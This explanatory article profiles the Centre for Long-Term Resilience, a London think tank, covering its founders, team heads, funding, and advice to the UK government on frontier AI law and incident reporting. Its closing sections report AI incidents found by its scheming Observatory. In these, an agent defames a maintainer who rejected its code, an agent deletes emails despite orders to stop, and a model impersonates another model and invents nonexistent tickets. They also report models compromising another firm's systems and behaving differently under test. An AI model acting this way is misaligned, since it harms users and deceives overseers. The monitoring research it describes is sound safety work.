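# The leaders of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and their advice to the UK government

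## Who founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and who has led it?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a think tank in London that advises the UK government on how to prevent catastrophes and cope with those it cannot prevent. Most of its work concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and biology. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther left jobs in the civil service to found it in November 2019. Mercer became chief executive, and Dannreuther was a director until the end of 2024. CLTR had 15 employees in the year to November 2024.

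The founders call their subject "extreme risks", which CLTR's *About* page defines as high-impact threats with global reach. Its examples include pandemics (natural or engineered with AI), major accidents from the use of AI in critical national infrastructure, AI-driven threats to democracies, and the handover of increasingly important decisions to AI systems. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also fit the definition, but CLTR does not currently work on them.

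CLTR compares resilience to an insurance policy, in which small, cheap changes now guard against a rare but enormous loss. The comparison is only partly apt, because insurers can price house fires from long records, while no such record exists for engineered pandemics. Officials therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and CLTR's role is to bring it to them.

CLTR has three programmes, which it set out in a notice in spring 2022. The biosecurity programme covers natural pandemics, laboratory leaks and bioweapons. The AI programme deals largely with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Within government, this work is most relevant to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The risk management programme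 deals with how the state assigns responsibility for threats of any kind: who must spot them, who judges how bad they could get, and who must then act.

CLTR offers officials "extra hands" because, in its view, the political problem of the day always crowds out the long-term one. The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes this work. (The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and reasoning, where money and careers do the most good.) CLTR's staff give advice, convene workshops, and "red-team" policy decisions, which means attacking a plan to find its weak spots. They also help to place experts inside government. These placements may matter more than they seem to, because an expert on placement can sit with the officials who write the draft, while an outside report competes with every other outside report.

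### The founders and the founding date

Both founders had worked at the Department for International Development, which then ran British foreign aid. Mercer, a lawyer by training, was its Head of External Affairs and had been a policy adviser and speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office. Before that, according to CLTR's *Angus Mercer* page, he was on the senior management team of a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. He has a master's degree in global governance and diplomacy from Oxford.

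Dannreuther had moved around more, working across seven government departments and finishing as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of Whitehall. While in government she co-founded HIPE, a grassroots group that uses data and evidence to help civil servants have the most impact in their careers. These details come from her profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge where Mercer was also a research affiliate. According to the profile, in the early years she led on relations with academics, on how institutions make decisions, and on how to communicate extreme risks. By May 2024 her title was Head of External Affairs.

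Neither founder came from a laboratory or an AI company. They knew how government departments make decisions, and they turned to universities for the science.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was founded in November 2019, though some sources say 2020 or 2021. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a copy of the official filings, gives 11 November 2019 as the date of incorporation, and Prospect's *The woman preparing the UK for extreme risks* (2022) reports that both founders left senior Whitehall jobs that month. The centre was previously called Alpenglow, according to the EA Forum, and the company behind it still had that name in 2025. The new name was in use by April 2021, when a funder made a grant under it. The 2021 founding date probably comes from an undated line on CLTR's website about being "set up five years ago", which someone reading in 2026 would take to mean 2021.

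They started weeks before Covid-19 reached Britain, and the timing helped them. Dannreuther told Prospect that people often knew little about these topics at the outset, and that the pandemic had since given far more of them personal experience of an extreme risk.

In the same interview she sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and structural harm. An accident might be a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or, on a larger scale, the failure of a national transport network. Misuse would mean hostile people exploiting AI already built into critical infrastructure. Structural harm would mean someone using AI to arrange the world to suit themselves and entrench one set of values almost irreversibly. Prospect published the interview on 8 December 2022, about a week after the release of ChatGPT, when few politicians had thought much about these dangers.

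### *Future Proof*

CLTR's first major publication, *Future proof*, came out in June 2021. In it, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) made recommendations to the UK government on biosecurity, AI, risk management, and funding for research on extreme risks. They appealed partly to national standing, arguing that Britain had some of the best academics in the field and should have policy to match, and that the United States was already taking significant steps. They also argued that fairly small changes would greatly improve resilience.

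The lead author, Toby Ord, is an Oxford philosopher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Dannreuther was reluctant to give Prospect a figure of her own, and called herself an optimist. Her reluctance is understandable, because CLTR was proposing modest reforms to civil servants, and a one-in-six chance of catastrophe would seem to call for far more drastic change.

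Several of the people who called for more research funding, one of the four areas, did that research for a living. They were well placed to know what the field lacked and may have been right, but they also stood to gain, so their advice on this point deserves less weight.

CSER credits the report to eleven authors. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther are the ones usually named, and the others are Haydn Belfield, Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung, Markus Anderljung, Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and Sam Hilton. Whittlestone went on to head CLTR's AI team and Nelson its biosecurity team, and Millett joined the board. Counting the founders, five of the eleven have led or governed the organisation. CLTR's later advice therefore came largely from the group that had written its first agenda. This helped keep the advice consistent, but it also meant that the people best placed to notice a mistake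 in the agenda had often helped write it.

### The heads of the three teams

For its first two years, CLTR consisted of its two founders. In December 2021 it announced its first hires, Whittlestone and Gabriella Overödder, and planned to grow to six people by the following summer.

| Team | Head | In post |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Jess Whittlestone | Announced December 2021, started March 2022, still head in May 2024; now Senior Adviser |
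| AI | Hamish Hobbs | Director of AI Policy by November 2025 |
| Biosecurity | Sophie Rose | Appointed after Ginns, probably in mid-2022 |
| Biosecurity | Cassidy Nelson | Appointed after Rose and before May 2024 |
| Risk management | James Ginns | Appointed about April 2022, and head since then |

Whittlestone came to CLTR from Cambridge, where she was deputy director of a programme on the future of AI that CSER ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. She has a doctorate in behavioural science and a first degree in mathematics and philosophy. When CLTR (2021) announced her appointment, it noted that she had already advised government bodies, including the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

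Rose was appointed to build CLTR's biosecurity programme from nothing. She had been a research fellow at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, and early in the pandemic she co-founded 1Day Sooner, a non-profit that represents people who want to take part in high-impact medical studies. The best-known studies of this kind are human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment quickly. CLTR reported that nearly 40,000 people had expressed interest in such a trial for Covid-19 by the time she was appointed.

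Nelson took over as head of the team, and Rose stayed on as its senior analyst. Nelson is a medical doctor who worked in communicable disease control in Australia, consulted for the World Health Organization, and co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord also worked. According to CLTR, her doctoral research was on detecting new pathogens that could cause pandemics.

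Overödder was a sustainability consultant and then executive director of Effective Altruism Sweden before joining CLTR as operations manager and strategy adviser. In that role she managed the organisation's growth from two people to six day-to-day. By May 2024 she was chief of staff, and that November she became a company director.

CLTR's *Our Team* page for May 2024 listed eleven people, six of whom worked on policy in the three teams. The AI team was the largest, with Whittlestone and two policy managers, Ben Robinson and Tommy Shaffer Shane. Nelson and Rose worked on biosecurity, and Ginns was the only one working on risk management.

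### James Ginns and the national risk assessment

Ginns, the outsider among the team heads, was previously Chief Risk Officer of Cathay Pacific, the Hong Kong airline, and held other senior posts in the Swire Group. He had also managed a United Nations centre for Vietnamese refugees in Hong Kong and advised the Mekong Club, a non-profit there. CLTR hired him to work out how governments could build systems that withstand the worst risks. An airline is a reasonable place to learn this because it has to plan seriously for disasters, and CLTR draws some of its ideas from private-sector risk management.

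The clearest claim of success for this programme concerns the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of emergencies that could hit the country. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a donor adviser's profile from August 2023, credits CLTR with contributing to two changes. Officials now look five years ahead in the assessment instead of two, and they have started a separate exercise on chronic risks, which build up slowly.

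Assessing risks over five years instead of two changes what the assessment includes. A disaster that strikes on average once a century has about a 2 per cent chance of happening at least once within two years, and about a 5 per cent chance within five. A ranking that weighs likelihood against impact will therefore place it higher under the longer window. A two-year assessment can also more or less assume that AI and biotechnology will stay as they are, but that assumption would be unreasonable over five years.

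It is harder to say how much of this was due to CLTR. Founders Pledge write only that CLTR "contributed to" the changes, and they were writing to persuade donors to give it money. They also don't single out Ginns. The founders had published proposals on risk management ten months before he arrived, and by then a pandemic had shown the need for longer foresight more convincingly than any think tank could. In the profile, Founders Pledge also mention that CLTR gave evidence in person on the UK Resilience Framework to Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, and that it supported a report on extreme risks by the Institute for Government, another London think tank. These activities show that CLTR took part in the debate, but not that it persuaded the government.

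### The board

CLTR is a private company limited by guarantee. It has no share capital, so it has no shareholders to take a profit, and its members promise to pay a fixed sum if the company fails. A company of this type can also register as a charity, which makes its directors trustees as well, but the company record lists CLTR's directors only as directors.

In May 2024 the board had four directors. Two were the founders, Mercer and Dannreuther, who were also part of the centre's management. The others were Anna Joy-Rickard of the Tony Blair Institute and Richard Parr, an adviser to the Good Food Institute Europe. Overödder and Millett joined on 20 November 2024, and Dannreuther resigned on 31 December. Endole's copy of the filings shows no other change of director in the months that followed, which would leave Mercer, Overödder, Joy-Rickard, Parr and Millett on the board.

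The filings show that Overödder, CLTR's first operations manager, became both a director and a "person with significant control", the legal label for somebody who can, for instance, cast more than a quarter of the votes or appoint most of the board. Dannreuther, one of the two people who had built CLTR, gave up the same status on the day she resigned. The two changes in control happened within six weeks. The filings give no reason for Dannreuther's departure, and neither she nor CLTR appears to have explained it publicly. By April 2026 the team page no longer listed her.

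CLTR also has an advisory council, whose members include George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. Such councils normally give advice and make introductions, while the directors hold the legal duties.

### Funding and effective altruism

Most of CLTR's early money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs a grant process for a few wealthy donors. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 from him to Alpenglow Group Limited, his third-largest grant of that round. The fund listed a further $885,000 later that year. By June 2022, the total from this source had passed $2.8 million, according to the EA Forum.

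The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, of whom there were six in the first round of 2021, each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and an app combines these estimates with the donors' own. The fund says this system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, rather than looking for projects that excite them all. A large grant is therefore evidence that at least one recommender was enthusiastic, not that they all agreed. Tallinn's money reached Alpenglow through the Centre for Effective Altruism, which the fund listed as the receiving charity. This is weak evidence that Alpenglow was not a registered charity in 2021, since donors sometimes use such a route for tax reasons.

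Smaller sums came from funders with similar interests. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) records $100,000 for improving the UK's resilience to existential and global catastrophic risks, and the Powoki Foundation, which is concerned with advanced AI and synthetic biology, gave another $100,000. The main exception is a private foundation, unnamed on the EA Forum, which gave over £1 million and usually focuses on impact investing, social responsibility and help for poorer countries.

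In August 2024, CLTR received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder whose priorities include AI risk and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support* lists £4 million over three years, plus a pound for every pound that CLTR raised elsewhere, up to a further £3 million. CLTR announced the grant that October in *New grant announcement and match fund now live* (2024). Matching pushes a charity towards other donors only up to a point. If CLTR raised the full £3 million, Open Philanthropy would still provide £7 million of the £10 million total.

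CLTR used the money to hire staff. It had nine in August 2023 and hoped to have fifteen by 2025, which it achieved early. At the end of November 2024 it held £3.84 million in cash, up by more than £1 million in a year, but its net assets were only £272. This is probably because grant-funded organisations often record unspent grants as a liability until they have done the work.

CLTR says its inspirations include "some of the ideas of effective altruism", chiefly the habit of looking for problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also lists social justice and the academic study of global catastrophic risk. It calls itself independent and non-partisan, and says it gives government "genuinely impartial thinking".

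There is little reason to doubt CLTR's independence from party politics. Its largest grants were for general support rather than particular projects, which leaves a think tank freer than commissioned work does. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy also had no need to tell CLTR what to conclude about AI, because they chose an organisation that already shared their worries. But donors who choose think tanks by their concerns decide which concerns have full-time advocates in Whitehall, even if they never comment on a recommendation. An official who takes CLTR's advice on AI can reasonably trust that no party or client dictated it, but should still remember that CLTR chose to focus on extreme risks before it did the analysis, and that its main funders had made the same choice.

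## What have its AI leads told the UK government about regulating frontier AI?

CLTR's AI leads have argued since 2023 that the government should not rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. That year, Jess Whittlestone and her co-authors asked ministers to explore licensing and similar tools. CLTR later made a firmer request, for legislation on frontier AI by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, there is no such law, and the government says it does not want to pass one alone.

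### Whittlestone's position in 2023

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies to develop their models responsibly. Whittlestone thought these were a good starting point, but she told TIME that the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain was about to host, should push countries and companies towards real accountability and oversight instead of "pinky promises".

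She was also concerned about who was advising governments. Many specialists in AI safety and governance work for AI companies, which exposes them to conflicts of interest. Even an honest employee can find it hard to recommend a rule that would delay their employer's next product. Whittlestone wanted to take the extreme risks seriously without having that conflict herself. She was "somewhat skeptical" of the companies' claim that great benefits would come soon if governments let them carry on.

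She had herself worked on safety policy with prominent AI companies, and her co-authors on two 2023 papers included staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.) proposed testing whether a model could do serious harm, for example through cyber attacks, and whether it was inclined to. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) called for safety standards, ways to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building. Both papers asked for more scrutiny of the companies, so the collaboration does little to weaken her argument, although it does mean that company staff helped design the tests their employers' models would later undergo.

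Whittlestone, whose organisation is devoted to extreme risks, also told TIME that she was "almost worrying" that attention to them had gone too far. She thought British policy was neglecting more diffuse harms such as inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. She believed closer oversight of technology companies would help with both kinds of harm.

### The August 2023 briefing paper

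That August CLTR published a guide for policymakers, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Whittlestone was one of its five authors. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) observed that the government's white paper promised light, "pro-innovation" regulation, while the prime minister was talking about AI safety to other governments. They attributed this inconsistency to confusion about what the risks were, so they began by classifying them.

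They sorted the risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which each arises, because a measure works best at the source of a risk. CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023), a law firm's summary for its clients, highlights the same principle. Their paper has three stages, and most of its recommendations fit one of them.

| Stage | Main risks | What government should do |
|---|---|---|
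| Design, training and testing | Loss of privacy, theft and security flaws, environmental damage, dangerous capabilities | Get developers to report more about their models to regulators; promote training methods that protect personal data |
| Deployment and use | Accidents, careless deployment, deliberate misuse | Develop impact assessments before release and monitoring after it; set "red lines" for critical infrastructure; collect analysis of incidents |
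| Longer-term spread through society | Harms that build up as AI spreads | Track trends such as job displacement; coordinate the watermarking of AI-generated content |

The most serious risk at the first stage is that a model has dangerous capabilities and does not do what its designers intended. Janjeva and colleagues pointed out that there was no known method for making a system follow its designer's exact intentions. Their hypothetical example was a medical AI that is told to find drugs to prevent cancer and picks ones that kill healthy cells as well as cancerous ones. They wanted developers to test rigorously for such failures before release, ideally with outside experts auditing the results.

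At the second stage, they traced accidents to three causes. A system may receive an input that makes it malfunction, pursue a goal subtly different from the intended one, or have operators who are unable to monitor and control it. Their red lines applied to autonomous agents, AI systems that set themselves a series of tasks and work through them until they reach a goal. They said the government should state clearly where in critical infrastructure such agents must not be used, and why humans must control functions like the power supply and the nuclear deterrent.

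This way of sorting risks led to an argument for regulating AI models as well as their uses. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history from the Centre for the Governance of AI, British policy at the time was for existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use. A health regulator would oversee AI in hospitals, for instance, and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banks. But a flaw that enters a general-purpose model during training will appear in both places, and neither regulator is well placed to fix it. Janjeva and colleagues therefore called sector rules "necessary but not sufficient" and wanted further measures on how companies develop and first release certain models. The case for a frontier AI law depends on this argument.

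They were much more cautious about enforcement, asking the government only to "explore" how licensing, registration and liability could hold developers responsible. That was sensible in August 2023, when AISI did not yet exist and the government had little capacity to test a frontier model, let alone license one.

### Emergency powers and loss of control

Two years later CLTR was more direct about the powers it thought the government lacked. In September 2025 it published a report on how ready Britain was for a major AI security incident, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. According to Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies* concluded that the government did not have the powers it would need to intervene in a crisis and relied heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. Such commitments work well enough while a company and the government agree about a danger, but in an emergency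 they may not agree, and withdrawing a model could cost the company a lot of money.

CLTR then published two papers on frontier AI under Hamish Hobbs, its Director of AI Policy. *Securing a seat at the table* (December 2025) covered Britain's international role, and *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* (February 2026) covered what ministers could do at home.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. A customer service agent that issues unauthorised refunds is malfunctioning, but this isn't a loss of control if its owner can switch it off. It would be a loss of control if an agent had copied itself onto computers around the world and nobody could find all the copies. Whether a failure becomes a loss of control therefore depends partly on what people have prepared in advance,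 which governments can influence.

Experts disagree about when, "if ever", this would become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers. The Library also cited AISI's December 2025 finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. By November 2026 AISI was more worried. It wrote to the prime minister that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain".

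The government was already monitoring the risk when CLTR's February paper came out. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces an answer from that month in which Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, said that DSIT's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. It also records a March question about how departments were coordinating their preparations. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and that AISI was researching it. Neither the register nor the research gives ministers the power to order companies to act, which was the gap CLTR had described in September.

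Some other places have gone further than Britain and legislated. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, list a Californian law, a bill in the US Senate and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as frameworks that address loss of control and place obligations on developers.

### Where legislation stands in December 2026

The governing Labour Party had promised a law of this kind. Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the party's 2024 manifesto committed it to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government then began drafting a bill, but no such law followed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that DSIT wanted the bill to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally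 binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and a newly expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on AI policy. By September, more than 70 MPs and peers were asking Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Ministers announced some changes to the law and new arrangements for responding to incidents that month, but *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) describes these as "tweaks"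 aimed at security threats.

In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. AISI has no statutory right to see a model before release, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The committee called AISI's work invaluable but noted that AISI is not a regulator. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

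Burnham responded to the growing concern on 30 November by calling for international agreement on four "guardrails", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must be a force for good. He hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but announced no frontier AI bill. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now going through Parliament, would toughen rules for essential services and data centres to help organisations withstand attacks. It does not set safety rules for training or releasing frontier models.

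Reynolds, the business secretary, then ruled out a new law. He told the BBC on 6 December that such a law could lead to Britain losing access to the most advanced models, and that no single country could pass one alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. On the same programme Jaan Tallinn, the largest early donor to CLTR and an investor in Anthropic, went well beyond CLTR's request for legislation and said that AI training should pause.

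### Signs of influence on the government

Burnham's guardrails resemble the 2023 briefing paper in several places, including human control, reporting by developers and outside checks, but CLTR should not be credited for that. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister says his intervention came from AISI and from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Liam Byrne said the principles echoed a report by the business committee, which he chairs. Burnham had also spoken that weekend to the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind, who have the sort of conflict of interest that Whittlestone warned about in 2023, though some people in the companies were telling him that intervention was needed.

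The evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has access to officials is stronger than the evidence that it influences them. TIME reported that Whittlestone spent much of her time before the 2023 summit advising officials on the technical details behind AI policy. CLTR says it sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, using experts from its AI and biosecurity teams. The commentaries concerned how the state assesses risk rather than how it regulates AI companies.

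### The case against legislating early

The government's strongest argument is that a new regulator could put AISI's early access to AI models at risk, a fear Constantin attributes to officials. Losing that access would matter because AISI cannot warn ministers about models it has not seen. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, note that a few American and Chinese companies dominate advanced AI, and that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

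California and the European Union have passed rules, so a single jurisdiction can act. But California is home to many of the leading companies, and the European Union is a much larger market than Britain, so a company could more easily leave Britain or release its models there late. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

Reynolds's argument about access works better against a strict licensing system than against a narrow law like the bill DSIT was once preparing. A power to block releases might well make a company wary of Britain. The DSIT bill would have made existing promises binding, which is less of a threat to a company that intends to keep them. The company might still object to the legal liability, and the American government might object on its behalf, but the risk to access looks smaller.

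A second worry is that regulation would slow economic growth. Janjeva and colleagues replied in 2023 that delaying regulation would also harm the economy, because if people are afraid of AI they will not adopt it, and Britain will miss the benefits. The business committee made much the same argument in 2026, citing estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to national output. The argument is plausible but probably not decisive, since millions of people started using chatbots without a frontier AI law in place.

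Rules can also become outdated quickly. The Tony Blair Institute supported getting a bill right but warned that drafting it would be complex. The 2023 paper treats this uncertainty as a reason to regulate models early in their development, because nobody can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose system might cause in use. But a law on training could become outdated just as fast as a law on uses. Parliament could reduce this problem by putting general duties in the law and letting a regulator update the technical thresholds. Uncertainty is also a weaker reason to wait than it was. Ritchie, who supports regulation, concedes that the case for it in 2024 relied heavily on hypothetical future capabilities, but argues that those capabilities have now arrived.

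CLTR and the government disagree most clearly about what to do first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before any dedicated AI law at home. Janjeva and colleagues accepted that Britain could not protect itself alone, but thought it would persuade other countries more easily if it had already tried its policies at home. On the government's timetable, Britain will begin its G20 presidency asking other countries to accept independent checks on AI developers that it has not itself made compulsory.

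## How does it want AI incidents to be reported and detected?

CLTR wants the organisations that build and use AI to report its failures to the government. Tommy Shaffer Shane, a policy manager in CLTR's AI team, proposed a reporting system in 2024. He has since helped to build the Loss of Control Observatory, which searches public social media posts for evidence of failures and so does not depend on companies to report them.

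An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use causes harm or nearly does. An incident reporting regime is the set of rules and channels for reporting incidents to a public body that can learn from them and act.

### The 2024 proposal

Shaffer Shane argued in *AI incident reporting* that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of how AI was failing, and that the government should not have to learn about new harms from the news. CLTR released the paper shortly before the July 2024 general election, hoping, according to Verdict, that the next government would act on it.

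Shaffer Shane listed four kinds of incident that DSIT could miss. A general-purpose model might discriminate against people or pursue the wrong goal. A public body might use AI that wrongly stops someone's benefits or misjudges a student's exam. People might misuse AI for disinformation or to develop biological weapons. And AI companions, tutors and therapists might manipulate users who trust them, or give them dangerous advice. Some of these incidents would be reported to regulators, but he thought regulators were unlikely to notice new kinds of harm from frontier AI. CLTR had pointed out the same weakness in sector-by-sector regulation a year earlier.

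He wanted a system like those in aviation and medicine, where authorities routinely collect and investigate reports of failures. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* compares his proposed central hub to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates plane crashes in Britain. The government would use the reports to learn how AI was causing harm in practice, coordinate its response to a major incident, and get early warning of larger harms.

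AI failures are harder to spot than plane crashes. Someone who loses benefits because of a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved, and the department using it may not notice the fault either. A reporting regime for AI would therefore miss many failures unless somebody actively checked for them.

Shaffer Shane recommended three immediate steps:

1. The government should report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. It could do this by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithms they use.
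2. DSIT should ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps are.
3. DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents. It might start with a pilot database, which could eventually take in reports from every regulator.

Reports would go from departments and regulators to DSIT or another central body. None of the three steps would oblige an AI company to report anything. That made the plan cheap and fairly uncontroversial, but it left out the organisations that know most about the models. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* quotes Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capital investor, who said the plan made sense because investors want certainty.

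The paper's most prominent number, more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014, is weaker evidence than it looks. Shaffer Shane took it from a database of news reports kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The examples in Digital Watch include a deepfake of Keir Starmer and inaccurate pictures of Second World War soldiers generated by Google's Gemini model. Few people would put the Gemini pictures in the same category as an aviation accident. If officials collected everything of this kind, they could easily overlook the serious cases.

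A reporting system therefore needs a threshold for what people must report, perhaps with a voluntary channel for everything else. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers this choice, as well as whether to collect near misses and whether reports should go to a regulator. Companies may be more candid with a body that cannot fine them, but that body may also be unable to make them report.

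### Reporting since 2024

Neither the government's new arrangements for responding to AI incidents nor Andy Burnham's proposed guardrails yet require AI companies in Britain to report them. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Shaffer Shane had this sort of misuse in mind. The government found out about this attack because it was the victim, but it might not hear about AI's part in a similar attack on a private company.

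Events in the summer of 2026 greatly strengthened the case for compulsory reporting. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) recall that OpenAI ran a security test without enough safeguards and its models compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then found similar incidents of their own that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. By late September, the known cases looked like a small part of the problem. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly.

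Those first incidents began in tests, but the 2024 proposal was about AI systems already in use. A regime limited to those systems could miss some of the most serious events, so the definition of an incident should probably cover any test that affects outsiders.

A duty on the leading companies would also leave a gap, because there may be no company watching how people use freely available models on local machines. Matias and Zhang point out that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting that is independent of the developers, and the Observatory is one attempt to provide it.

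### How the Observatory works

The Observatory looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users do not want. Most evidence of scheming had come from experiments, and *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists several problems with these. A model may behave differently if it detects a test, and researchers may set up a scenario that practically invites bad behaviour. Even a good experiment does not show how often scheming happens in ordinary use.

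Existing incident databases do not solve this problem, because they rely heavily on news reports, and journalists rarely cover technical failures that hurt nobody. The databases can also be slow. Even the European Union's AI Act allows 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, while Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes.

They instead collected transcripts of chats between users and AI systems that people had posted on X (formerly Twitter). They covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed the posts down in four stages.

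| Stage | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A search finds posts that mention AI, include a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and have an image or a link to a chatbot conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | A cheap language model removes clearly irrelevant posts and keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the evidence in each post from 0 to 9 | 895 posts scoring 5 or more |
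| Incident analysis | Software groups posts about the same event, and researchers check the most widely shared cases | 698 incidents |

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot with clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned (contrary to what the user or developer wants), covert, or both. An ordinary mistake must also be a less plausible explanation. But the evidence can be partial, the behaviour can be minor, and there can be some doubt about the post's credibility. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore call the 698 cases "scheming-related". A case where an agent openly ignores an instruction can count as one.

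The incident count depends heavily on the threshold, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A threshold of 6 would have left 182, and a threshold of 7 only 30. No incident scored 9.

The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. After the volunteer who maintains it rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for anything like this.

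Other cases were less elaborate. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and carried on after several commands to stop. Another AI system stood in for a different company's model for seven hours and presented itself as that model. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist. Some incidents did real damage, including the loss of two and a half years of student submissions from a live database, but most of the harm was small or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents.

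### The rise in incidents

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed pre-screening rose 1.7-fold over the same period, so the number of incidents per such post nearly tripled.

This calculation corrects for growth in general talk about scheming. If people had posted more but the share of posts with good evidence had stayed the same, both figures would have risen equally. The calculation does not correct for growth in the use of agents. If people gave agents five times as much work in the last month as in the first, incidents would rise about fivefold even if the agents behaved as before, and general talk about scheming might not keep pace. Greater use of agents may well be a large part of the explanation, since the popular agent framework OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during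 the five months. Users may also have become better at capturing convincing evidence.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept all this. They say their method cannot reliably track changes in how inclined models are to scheme, because nobody outside the companies knows how many interactions passed without incident. Their statistical tests show that the rise was not random day-to-day variation, but cannot identify its cause.

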